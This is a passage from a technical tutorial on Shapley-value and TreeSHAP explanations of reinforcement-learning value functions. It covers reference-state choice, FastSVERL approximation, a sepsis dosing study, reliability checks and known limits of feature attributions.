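Position contributes the most to both estimates, perhaps because the robot is close to its delivery point and will collect the reward whether or not it brakes. But the preference for braking comes entirely from speed, not position.

The subtraction is valid because the Shapley values of a difference between two functions are the differences between their Shapley values. For actions a and b,

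Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = [φ₀(a) − φ₀(b)] + Σ_i [φ_i(a) − φ_i(b)].

Both explanations must use the same reference states and the same rule for absent features. The comparison of delays in the XDQN air-traffic study was also a subtraction of this kind, but it used path contributions instead of Shapley values.

The baselines also matter if they differ between actions. In the road-sign example, turning right has a Q-value of 8 at the first junction and −1 at the second, so its baseline is 3.5. Turning left has values of 8 and 9, so its baseline is 8.5. At the first junction, the arrow and the distance together favour turning right by 5 points, but the baselines favour turning left by the same amount, so the two turns are tied. Someone who saw only the feature contributions would wrongly think the car had a strong reason to turn right.

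A difference of zero can also result from two effects that cancel. Suppose that knowing only the robot's position changes the preference for braking from 0 to 1, knowing only its speed changes it to 3, and knowing both changes it to 2. Position then adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, so its contribution is 0, just as in the table. Interaction values would show the two effects separately, as a main effect of +1 for position and an interaction share of −1.

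With more than two actions, it is natural to compare the chosen action with the second-best one or with the one a person expected. *Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also bases Shapley values on differences between actions, and proposes a version that averages these differences. An average over all alternatives can hide how close the top two actions are, because clearly bad actions may dominate it.

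Contributions to a difference show how much better the model predicts one action will be than another, not how likely the agent is to take it. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action would brake whether the predicted value of braking was higher by 2 points or by 0.1.

### When the action is an input feature

Some models have a single output and take the action as another input, so the action receives its own contribution, which is easy to misread. In *Nested Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Mandyam, Laudanski and colleagues (2021) computed SHAP values for a neural network trained by a form of fitted Q iteration to balance a pole on a cart. Of the five inputs, the cart's position had the largest SHAP values and the action had the smallest.

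The agent's choices can still matter. A Q-value assumes that the agent follows its policy after the first action. If the pole is nearly upright, good later pushes can make up for one bad push, so the estimates for left and right are close. The agent's choice between them still depends entirely on that small difference.

Including the action also takes credit away from the features that explain the choice. Suppose a robot's Q-values are:

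| | Battery low | Battery full |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | 20 | 20 |
| Work | 10 | 30 |

Let half of the reference rows have a low battery and half have the action "charge", independently of each other. The baseline is 20. With a low battery, the contributions are:

| | Battery | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Charge, estimate 20 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Work, estimate 10 | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| Difference, 10 | +5 | +5 |

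Half of the preference for charging goes to the action itself, which amounts to saying that the robot prefers charging because it is charging. To avoid this, the program can treat the action as fixed:

1. Set the action to "charge" in the input and in every reference row, and explain the estimate using only the state features.
2. Do the same with "work".
3. Subtract the second set of contributions from the first.

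The battery now contributes 0 to the value of charging and −10 to the value of working, so it accounts for the full 10-point difference between them. However, the procedure requires estimates for both actions in every reference state, including states where the training data may contain only one of them.

### Choose the reference states

In SVERL, the reference states are those the agent visits under its current policy. They could instead come from a replay buffer, the store of past experience that many algorithms train on, which also includes states from earlier policies. A third option is to use states recorded while an expert performed the task.

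The choice affects every number in the explanation. Suppose a robot's estimated return is 20 points if its battery is charged plus 10 points if the aisle is clear, and the two features are independent. For a state with a charged battery and a clear aisle, the estimate is 30:

| | Current policy | Replay buffer | Expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of states with a charged battery | 95% | 50% | 100% |
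| Share of states with a clear aisle | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Baseline | 24 | 15 | 28 |
| Battery's contribution | +1 | +10 | 0 |
| Aisle's contribution | +5 | +5 | +2 |
| Average size over the reference states, battery | 1.9 | 10 | 0 |
| Average size over the reference states, aisle | 5 | 5 | 3.2 |

The battery is the most important feature in the replay buffer column, and the aisle is the most important in the other two. All three columns use the same model. The battery looks unimportant under the current policy because the robot has learned to keep it charged.

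States from the current policy are the best default because they represent the situations the agent now encounters, and they are the right choice for explaining why a value estimate is higher or lower than usual. A replay buffer suits a study of what the model learned over all of training. Expert data can show how the agent's situation differs from a good one. In the example, a robot's empty battery would get a contribution of −20. But if the expert visits states that the agent never encountered in training, the value estimates there may be poor, which would make the baseline inaccurate too.

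Removing particular episodes from the reference data has a similar effect. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (2021) describes an agent that controls a robot arm, with some episodes left out of this data. Removing all failed episodes, for example, raises the baseline and may make an ordinary state look bad. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives a simpler example, using a model that adds up its inputs. Replacing a reference row of zeros with 100 random rows of values between 0 and 10 changed the contributions drastically.

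The number of reference states also matters. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) explained neural networks using repeated random samples of hospital data as the background. The SHAP values and feature rankings varied between samples, but less so when the samples were larger. Rankings were more stable for the most and least important features than for those in the middle.

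The reference states can also be too uniform to give a useful explanation. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) explained several agents that play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, using states that each agent visited itself. One agent always took the same action, so its behaviour never departed from its average and its features had negligible contributions. States it did not usually visit might show whether it would ever act differently.

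A global ranking depends on which states it summarises, even if the reference states stay fixed. Mandyam and colleagues also trained a model to recommend potassium doses for 400 patients with healthy kidneys and 123 with kidney disease. Potassium and creatinine, a measure of kidney function, mattered more in the group with kidney disease. A single ranking for all patients would partly hide this difference, because the healthy group is over three times as large. As a check, they assigned group labels at random in the pole-balancing task, and the two groups then had the same feature rankings.

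Signed averages can't replace such a ranking. Beechey and colleagues prove that when contributions to a prediction are computed with conditional averages over the policy's own states, each feature's contributions average exactly zero, even if the features are correlated. The result doesn't apply to contributions to outcomes, because their baseline is the return of an agent that sees no features in the explained state, not an average over states. The 2023 paper also defines a global outcome measure, which is calculated by hiding a feature in every state instead of one. By this measure, the column contributed 1.43 points of return in a second gridworld and the row contributed 0.64.

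### Covers left over from older policies

Path-dependent contributions use the covers stored in the trees, so the user doesn't choose the reference states. In GBRL, the early trees' covers still reflect the states that an inexperienced agent visited, which can change the contributions considerably.

Take a tree from early in training that outputs +4 if the battery is charged and −4 if it is empty. Suppose the battery was empty in 60% of the states in its batch but is now empty in only 5%:

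| | Average output of the tree | Contribution of a charged battery |
|---|---|---|
| Covers from training | −0.8 | +4.8 |
| States from the current policy | +3.6 | +0.4 |

The old covers make the contribution twelve times as large. In the full model, later trees have covers from later policies, so the baseline is a sum of averages over many sets of states. It may not equal the average estimate under any single policy.

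The mismatch also occurs when the trees are trained on a fixed dataset. In fitted Q iteration, the covers reflect the recorded states, which may come from a policy very different from the learned one. XDQN reduces the mismatch by regularly training new trees on recent states, but its covers still include some older states.

Besides switching to interventional contributions, one remedy is to run states from the current policy through the finished trees and count how many reach each node, as Fang and colleagues did with training data. If no current state reaches a node, all the counts below it are zero, and the program has to use the old covers there.

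### Approximate the three explanations with FastSVERL

Exact SVERL explanations are feasible only in small tasks because the calculation considers every set of features and averages over all states. Minesweeper on a four-by-four board, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, was close to the limit. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduced FastSVERL, which trains models to estimate the contributions.

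For a prediction or for behaviour, it works as follows:

1. Sample states that the agent visits, and hide a random set of features in each by replacing their values with a marker.
2. Train a first model to predict the value estimate, or the action probability, from the features that remain. Different states can look the same once features are hidden, so the best the model can do is predict their average. This is the conditional average that the Shapley formula needs.
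3. Train a second model to output a contribution φ_i for every feature, by minimising the average of [ f(S) − f(∅) − Σ_(i∈S) φ_i ]² over sampled states and sets S. Here f is the first model, and the probability of drawing each set comes from the Shapley weights.
4. If the contributions for a state don't add up to the estimate minus the baseline, divide the gap equally among the features.

With enough data and flexible enough models, this gives the exact Shapley values. Once trained, the second model can explain a new state in a single step.

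Explaining outcomes requires one more model, which estimates the return of an agent that acts on partial information in the state being explained and normally in every other state. A single model covers all combinations of states and hidden features, so the program doesn't have to solve a separate learning problem for each combination.

Beechey and Şimşek checked the accuracy in a small version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where they could compute the exact answers. The mean squared errors for action probabilities, returns and outcome contributions were all below 0.01. That means a typical error of less than 0.1, which could still matter for a contribution of 0.25 like those in the road-sign example. Outcome contributions were less accurate when trained on estimated returns instead of exact ones, because errors carried over from one model to the next.

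Training still settled after roughly a million updates per model in much larger versions, which had 24 to 36 features and, in the largest, at least 280 billion states. For these versions, Beechey and Şimşek could report only the training loss, which measures how well the second model fits the first but not how close the contributions are to their true values.

Their experiments are also relevant to choosing reference states. Training the first model on the replay buffer gave larger errors than training it on fresh states from the final policy. Weighting each stored state by the recorded action's probability under the current policy, relative to its probability under the policy that took it, reduced the errors, but they were still larger than with fresh states.

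Explanations can lag behind an agent that is still learning. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation models alongside an agent and found that errors rose sharply whenever the policy changed quickly. Errors stayed fairly low with 10 or 50 explanation updates per policy update, but one or two were not enough.

Another version omits the first model and uses the output for one randomly chosen matching state instead of the average. In tests, it halved the training time and was as accurate as training on exact averages.

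The algorithms from the earlier sections can already quickly compute path-dependent and interventional contributions to a boosted-tree value function's predictions. FastSVERL is more useful for conditional contributions and for explaining behaviour and outcomes, which those algorithms don't cover.

### What the contributions explain in a sepsis study

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and doctors disagree about when to treat it with glucocorticoids, a group of anti-inflammatory drugs. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dosing policy trained on the records of 3,070 intensive-care patients and tested on 372 from another database. Each day, the policy chose one of ten dose levels based on 17 features, such as heart rate and blood glucose. Its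 value function was a neural network trained with a method that lowers the estimates for doses that are rare in the data.

The SHAP analysis was applied to the recommended dose, so it explains the policy's behaviour. A positive contribution from heart rate would mean that the patient's heart rate raised the recommended dose, not that it improved the expected outcome. To explain why the policy preferred one dose to another, the researchers would have had to subtract each feature's contribution to one dose's Q-value from its contribution to the other's.

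Sex, heart rate, systolic blood pressure and respiratory rate had the most influence on both the learned policy and the clinicians' decisions. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy uses information doctors would recognise. But relying on the same features can still lead to different treatment. In the second database, the policy recommended glucocorticoids for 21.5% of patients on the first day, whereas clinicians gave them to 46.5%.

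The study's value estimates are either too high or on a different scale from the stated reward, and contributions to them would have the same problem. The final reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death, and one version of the reward added at most 0.15 per day for up to seven days. In the main database, 38.6% of patients died, so the clinicians' average return could not exceed about 0.23 + 1.05 = 1.28, even if every patient earned the maximum every day. The study's estimates were 1.84 for the clinicians and 1.94 for the learned policy.

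Zhang and colleagues warn against reading the SHAP results as evidence of causal treatment effects. Doctors may have based their decisions on things the records omit, such as how well they had controlled the source of the infection. For example, if the recommended dose changes with sex, that doesn't show that men and women respond differently to the drug. Zhang and colleagues regard the policy as a source of hypotheses and say its recommendations need testing in prospective trials.

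## Check whether an explanation can be trusted

Contributions can look plausible even when the program that computed them has a bug, or when the program is correct but another training run would have produced a quite different model. The checks below start with the easiest.

### Add up the contributions

Local accuracy should hold for every explained input, apart from rounding. In the first section's robot example, 10 + 2 + 1.5 equals the prediction of 13.5. If a program omitted the learning rate, it would report 4 and 3 instead of 2 and 1.5, and the total would be 17. Comparing the total with the prediction also catches a missing constant F₀, or an explanation that uses more trees than the prediction did.

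It can't catch credit that goes to the wrong feature. If the program swapped the two columns, the total would still be 13.5.

### Try models with known answers

Models A and B are good test cases for a TreeSHAP program. For a person with both symptoms, the Shapley values of Fever and Cough should be 30 and 30 in Model A, and 30 and 35 in Model B. But no path in either tree splits twice on the same feature, so these tests would miss a bug in how the program handles repeated features. Comparing its output with the brute-force calculation on small random trees covers such cases.

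The learned value function can also be wrong, even if the explanation describes it accurately. If a simulator is small enough to compute a policy's true values, one can explain both the true and the learned value functions using the same reference states. Shapley values are additive, so subtracting the true function's contributions from the learned function's gives each feature's contribution to the learning error. If the battery gets +5 in the learned function and +2 in the true one, 3 of the 5 points come from that error.

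Simulated data can test training and explanation together, but the division of credit that counts as correct has to be chosen carefully. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* uses 50 simulated features in ten correlated groups of five, and counts an equal division of credit within each group as correct. A model that relies on only one of the five features in a group would score badly on this test, even if its explanation correctly gave that feature all of the group's credit.

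### Refit the model

Retraining the model with a new random seed shows how much an explanation depends on chance. *First-Mover Bias* includes such a test on breast cancer data with 30 features, many of them near-copies, such as a tumour's radius and perimeter. The standard procedure was to tune XGBoost and explain the best model. Over 50 repetitions on the same data, the average correlation between the importance rankings was only 0.38, where 1 means identical rankings. Averaging the SHAP values of up to 30 separately trained models raised the correlation to 0.93.

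Averaging contributions over separately trained models makes the feature rankings more stable, but adding trees to a single model doesn't. On the simulated data, with a correlation of 0.9 within groups, ranking stability was 0.958 for an ordinary tuned model and 0.938 for a model with about 15,000 trees. Averages over separately trained models reached 0.977, even when the models differed only in their seeds. However, these averages explain the models' average prediction, so they don't exactly explain the agent's estimates if it uses just one of the models.

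Retraining with new seeds alone shows only part of the instability. When the researchers combined seven seeds with seven simulated datasets, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variation in importance and the choice of data for 38%. A full check therefore also requires redrawing the training data. For a value function, it makes sense to redraw whole episodes, because the steps within an episode are related. It also helps to keep the policy fixed, since an agent retrained from scratch may learn a different policy with different true values.

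The most important features in a ranking may be more stable than the rest. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of training runs. For tree ensembles, the average correlation between full rankings was 0.76 to 0.79, lowered by many features that had almost no importance and changed places at random. The top five features were more consistent. For gradient boosting, their average overlap was 0.80 (shared features divided by distinct features across both sets). Between different types of model, the overlap was only 0.44, so a ranking that is stable across seeds may still depend on the type of model.

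Some instability is unavoidable. If two equally accurate models rank the battery and its charge light in opposite orders, any ranking that stays the same for both models must either contradict one of them or leave the two features tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof of this trade-off. It also derives a formula for boosted trees, in which the credit given to two features with correlation ρ differs by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), or 5.3 at ρ = 0.9. The formula needed an empirical correction.

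Refitting the model can't reveal an error that every run repeats. A noise feature with many possible split thresholds may look important in every model, and every value function trained on the same records may overestimate the value of the same rare action.

### Turn a contribution into a range

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (October 2026) describes a way to estimate, without refitting the model, how fragile a contribution is. The method keeps all the splits fixed and calculates how the contributions would change if the leaves held a few more training examples.

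In a classification tree, a leaf that contains N examples, n of them positive, outputs n/N. If the leaf gains m examples with unknown labels, its output lies between n/(N + m), if none of them is positive, and (n + m)/(N + m), if all are. For fixed splits and reference data, a Shapley value is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs, so the ranges for the leaves give a range for each contribution.

The user chooses the total number of extra examples, s. The pessimistic version places them one at a time, each in the leaf where it would change the contribution most. The averaging version distributes them at random and averages the resulting limits, which gives a narrower range.

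Suppose Model A is a classification tree that outputs 0.8 for people with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, with 20 training examples in each leaf. For a person with both symptoms, Fever's Shapley value is

3/8·w_both + 1/8·w_fever − 3/8·w_cough − 1/8·w_neither = 0.30,

where each w is the output of one leaf. With s = 2, the pessimistic lower limit comes from putting both extra examples in the cough-only leaf and counting them as positive. That leaf's output rises from 0 to 2/22, which lowers the contribution to 0.266. The upper limit of 0.311 comes from putting them in the fever-only leaf instead. With 200 examples per leaf, the range would be only 0.296 to 0.301.

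One experiment used a decision tree that predicts diabetes. For one patient, the contributions of blood glucose and body mass index had sizes of 0.137 and 0.130. With s = 2, their pessimistic ranges were 0.133 to 0.141 and 0.122 to 0.135. These overlap, so the method couldn't rank the two features, but both ranges were clearly above the range for age, 0.053 to 0.073. Overlap doesn't prove that the order could reverse, because the limits of the two ranges may require different leaf outputs and so might not occur together. A range for the difference between the two contributions would be a more precise test.

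The researchers also retrained models on 100 resampled versions of each of four datasets, and checked whether contributions with wider ranges varied more between the retrained models. The correlation was 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests but only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. The ranges therefore indicate which contributions are most likely to change with retraining, at least in forests. But a correlation doesn't show that the ranges are wide enough to cover this variation, and the method doesn't account for the changes in splits that retraining causes. In forests, the ranges also tended to be wider when the predicted class was less certain.

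In a separate simulation, ranking features by the smallest absolute value in each contribution's range separated relevant features from noise slightly better than ordinary SHAP did (AUC 0.83 versus 0.82). A correction based on left-out training examples reached 0.85.

All these experiments concern classification with decision trees or random forests. Contributions in boosted trees are also weighted sums of leaf outputs, but the ranges for the leaves don't apply. A leaf in a boosted regression tree holds a value fitted to residuals, which isn't naturally limited to between 0 and 1, so the user would have to supply a plausible range of returns. An extra example would also change the residuals that later trees learn from, whereas the trees in a forest are independent. Refitting is therefore still the more direct test for a boosted value function.

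### Change a feature and run the model again

The next check is to replace one feature's value, hold the others fixed and compare the change in the prediction with that feature's contribution in the explanation. If the model has no interactions, replacing the feature with its value from each reference row lowers the output, on average, by exactly the feature's interventional contribution.

When features interact, a feature's contribution can differ from the average effect of replacing its value. For the person with both symptoms in Model B, replacing Cough lowers the output by 45 points on average, but Cough's contribution is 35. The 10-point gap is the half of the interaction that the Shapley value assigns to Fever. When the gap is large, the contribution is a poor guide to the effect of changing the feature.

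Boosted trees allow an unusually thorough version of this check. If only one feature varies, the output can change only at the model's thresholds for that feature. Running the model once between each pair of neighbouring thresholds, and once beyond each end, gives the complete curve for that feature. A feature with 200 thresholds needs 201 runs.

Like interventional contributions, the check can involve impossible inputs. For a value function, it also shows only how the estimate changes. Finding out how the return would change requires running the agent in a simulator from the altered state.

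### Contributions don't reveal the effect of a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that contributions can't replace this check in general. The theorem covers every method that is both complete (locally accurate) and linear, including SHAP. Linear here means that if a model only adds separate feature effects, each feature's contribution depends only on its own effect.

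Suppose someone uses a feature's contribution to decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases slightly. They have one worst-case probability of being right among models whose output rises, and another among models whose output falls. According to the theorem, these two probabilities add up to at most 1, which is the total they would get by flipping a coin.

Two small trees that each estimate a robot's return from its battery level show why. The robot's battery is at 50%, and in every reference state it is at 90%.

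| Battery level | Below 45% | 45–55% | 55–65% | Above 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Tree 2 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 15 |

The battery's contribution is 20 − 15 = +5 in both trees, but charging the battery to 60% raises the estimate by 10 points in Tree 1 and lowers it by 10 in Tree 2. If the last column were 25 instead of 15, both contributions would be −5, even though nothing near 50% had changed.

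The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input, that some reference data lie outside the range of interest, and that the possible models include continuous piecewise linear functions. Boosted trees don't meet the last condition because their outputs are step functions. But the example shows that the argument works for step functions too, since one can choose any stepwise behaviour near the input and then adjust the output at distant reference values to produce any desired contribution.

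The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often contributions mislead people about trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on neural networks, using five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether raising it gave a higher average output than lowering it. Predicting this from SHAP values was close to random guessing in almost all experiments. They didn't test trees, so how often contributions mislead people about trees is unknown. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model as often as needed to answer it.

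*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives a more favourable result for single trees of limited depth. If the outputs are bounded and the data can take any value, SHAP values rule out some of the trees that could have produced the prediction. This is a weak guarantee, since the remaining trees may still predict different effects for the same change. A boosted model with thousands of trees can behave like one very deep tree, which the result doesn't cover.

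### Compare a second method

Comparing two methods is the best way to find bugs when both should give the same numbers, as TreeSHAP and the brute-force calculation should. Otherwise, the methods may disagree only because they define contributions differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

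Two methods can also agree on an explanation that is wrong. Path contributions and Shapley values usually agree closely, but Loecher and Qi point out that both overrate features with many different values.

A more independent comparison uses logic instead of averages. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if their values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that contains no unnecessary features. The paper shows that irrelevant features can have non-zero Shapley values and that relevant features can have Shapley values of zero.

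One of their examples, multiplied by 8, can describe a robot. Indoors, the estimated return is 8 points if the battery is charged and 0 if it is empty. Outdoors, it is 8 points in dry weather and 0 in rain. The three features are independent, and both values of each are equally likely, so the baseline is 4. For a robot that is indoors with an empty battery in dry weather, the estimate is 0 and the contributions are:

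| Location | Battery | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3 | +1 |

Being indoors with an empty battery already guarantees an estimate of 0, so the weather is irrelevant, but it still gets 1 point.

The opposite can happen when two effects cancel. Suppose a model predicts a benefit of 30 points from either of two medicines alone, 20 from both together and 0 from neither, and that all four cases are equally common. The average prediction is 20. For a patient who takes both, each medicine adds 5 points if the calculation includes it first and subtracts 5 if it includes it second, so each contribution averages to zero. Yet both medicines are relevant, because leaving out either one would change the prediction to 30.

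### What the counterexamples show

Huang and Marques-Silva studied classifiers with yes/no features and assumed that every combination of values is equally likely. Tree ensembles can meet these assumptions, since even a single tree can represent any function of yes/no features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds a proof that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones for any number of features.

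*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) discusses two possible criticisms, that such cases might be rare and that the original examples treated class labels as numbers. The second doesn't apply to value functions, because their outputs are already numbers. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers another possible reply, that Shapley values have other definitions. Switching between conditional and interventional averages wouldn't help here, because the two are equal when features are independent.

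The critics disagree more about the remedy than about the examples. In *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) blame the rule for computing f_x(S) and propose replacing it while keeping Shapley's formula. Their later overview, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), favours logic-based methods as an alternative to SHAP.

The counterexamples are correct, but they show only that Shapley values don't measure relevance. For someone who doesn't know where the robot is, learning that the weather is dry raises the expected return from 4 to 6, and the weather's contribution includes that effect. It doesn't follow that the prediction depended on the weather, or that a feature with a contribution of zero can safely be ignored.

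A boosted model of a value function can output thousands of slightly different values, so a set of features sufficient to guarantee the exact value may need to include almost every feature. It is more useful to find the features that guarantee that the estimate stays within, say, 1 point of its current value, or that the same action stays best.

### Why TreeSHAP is fast when the general problem is hard

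Several papers from 2025 prove that computing Shapley values for tree ensembles is intractable, which seems to contradict TreeSHAP's speed. The results concern different calculations. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compared them:

| Model output | Definition of absence | Independent features | Distribution given by a dataset |
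|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the trees (regression) | Interventional | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Sum of the trees (regression) | Conditional | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Class chosen by vote | Interventional | #P-hard | NP-hard |
| Class chosen by vote | Conditional | #P-hard | NP-hard |

"Polynomial" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A #P-hard problem is at least as difficult as counting the solutions to such a problem. These terms describe the worst case as problems grow, so a small model may still be easy to explain.

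Two differences resolve the apparent contradiction. The first is whether the trees' outputs are added together or counted as votes. A program can explain a sum one tree at a time, and *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) derives the fast algorithm from this property. A vote can't be explained this way, because one tree's effect on the winning class depends on how the others voted. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that explaining a vote is #P-hard even if every tree is small and the features are independent. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed, but the time grows roughly as m^k for k trees with m leaves each. Three trees with eight leaves each have 512 combinations of leaves, while 300 such trees have about 10^271.

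The second difference is how an absent feature is defined. Computing exact conditional contributions is NP-hard when features are correlated, even if the output is a sum. Path-dependent TreeSHAP avoids this by using the covers to compute a different average. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) therefore describes it as a biased estimate of conditional Shapley values, while interventional TreeSHAP is exact for its own definition of absence.

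A boosted value function and the difference between two action values both belong in the first two rows of the table, since each is computed as a sum. But choosing the best action involves a comparison, much like a vote, so fast algorithms for explaining the values don't give exact Shapley values for the choice.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature contributions. They organise the subject around five choices involved in defining such methods. Two of these, what it means for a feature to be absent and what the reference is, are central to tree models. The other three (the path, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule) matter mainly for other kinds of methods.

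For a boosted-tree value function, a reader needs at least the following information. The examples describe an imaginary study of the warehouse robot.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | The explained quantity, its unit and the discount factor, and whether the trees are the agent's own model or a copy | Q(brake) − Q(keep going), in points, γ = 0.99, from the agent's own trees |
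| Method | Path contributions, Shapley values or something else, and whether the calculation is exact | Exact Shapley values |
| Definition of absence | Path-dependent, interventional or conditional | Interventional |
| Reference data | The source and number of rows, and the resulting baseline | 1,000 states visited by the final policy; baseline 0.4 points |
| Software | Library, version and settings, because defaults differ | The shap package, with its version number and the option for interventional contributions |
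| Stability | What the researchers varied, how often, and how much the results changed | 20 refits on resampled episodes; speed ranked first in 19, while position and battery often changed places and are reported as tied |
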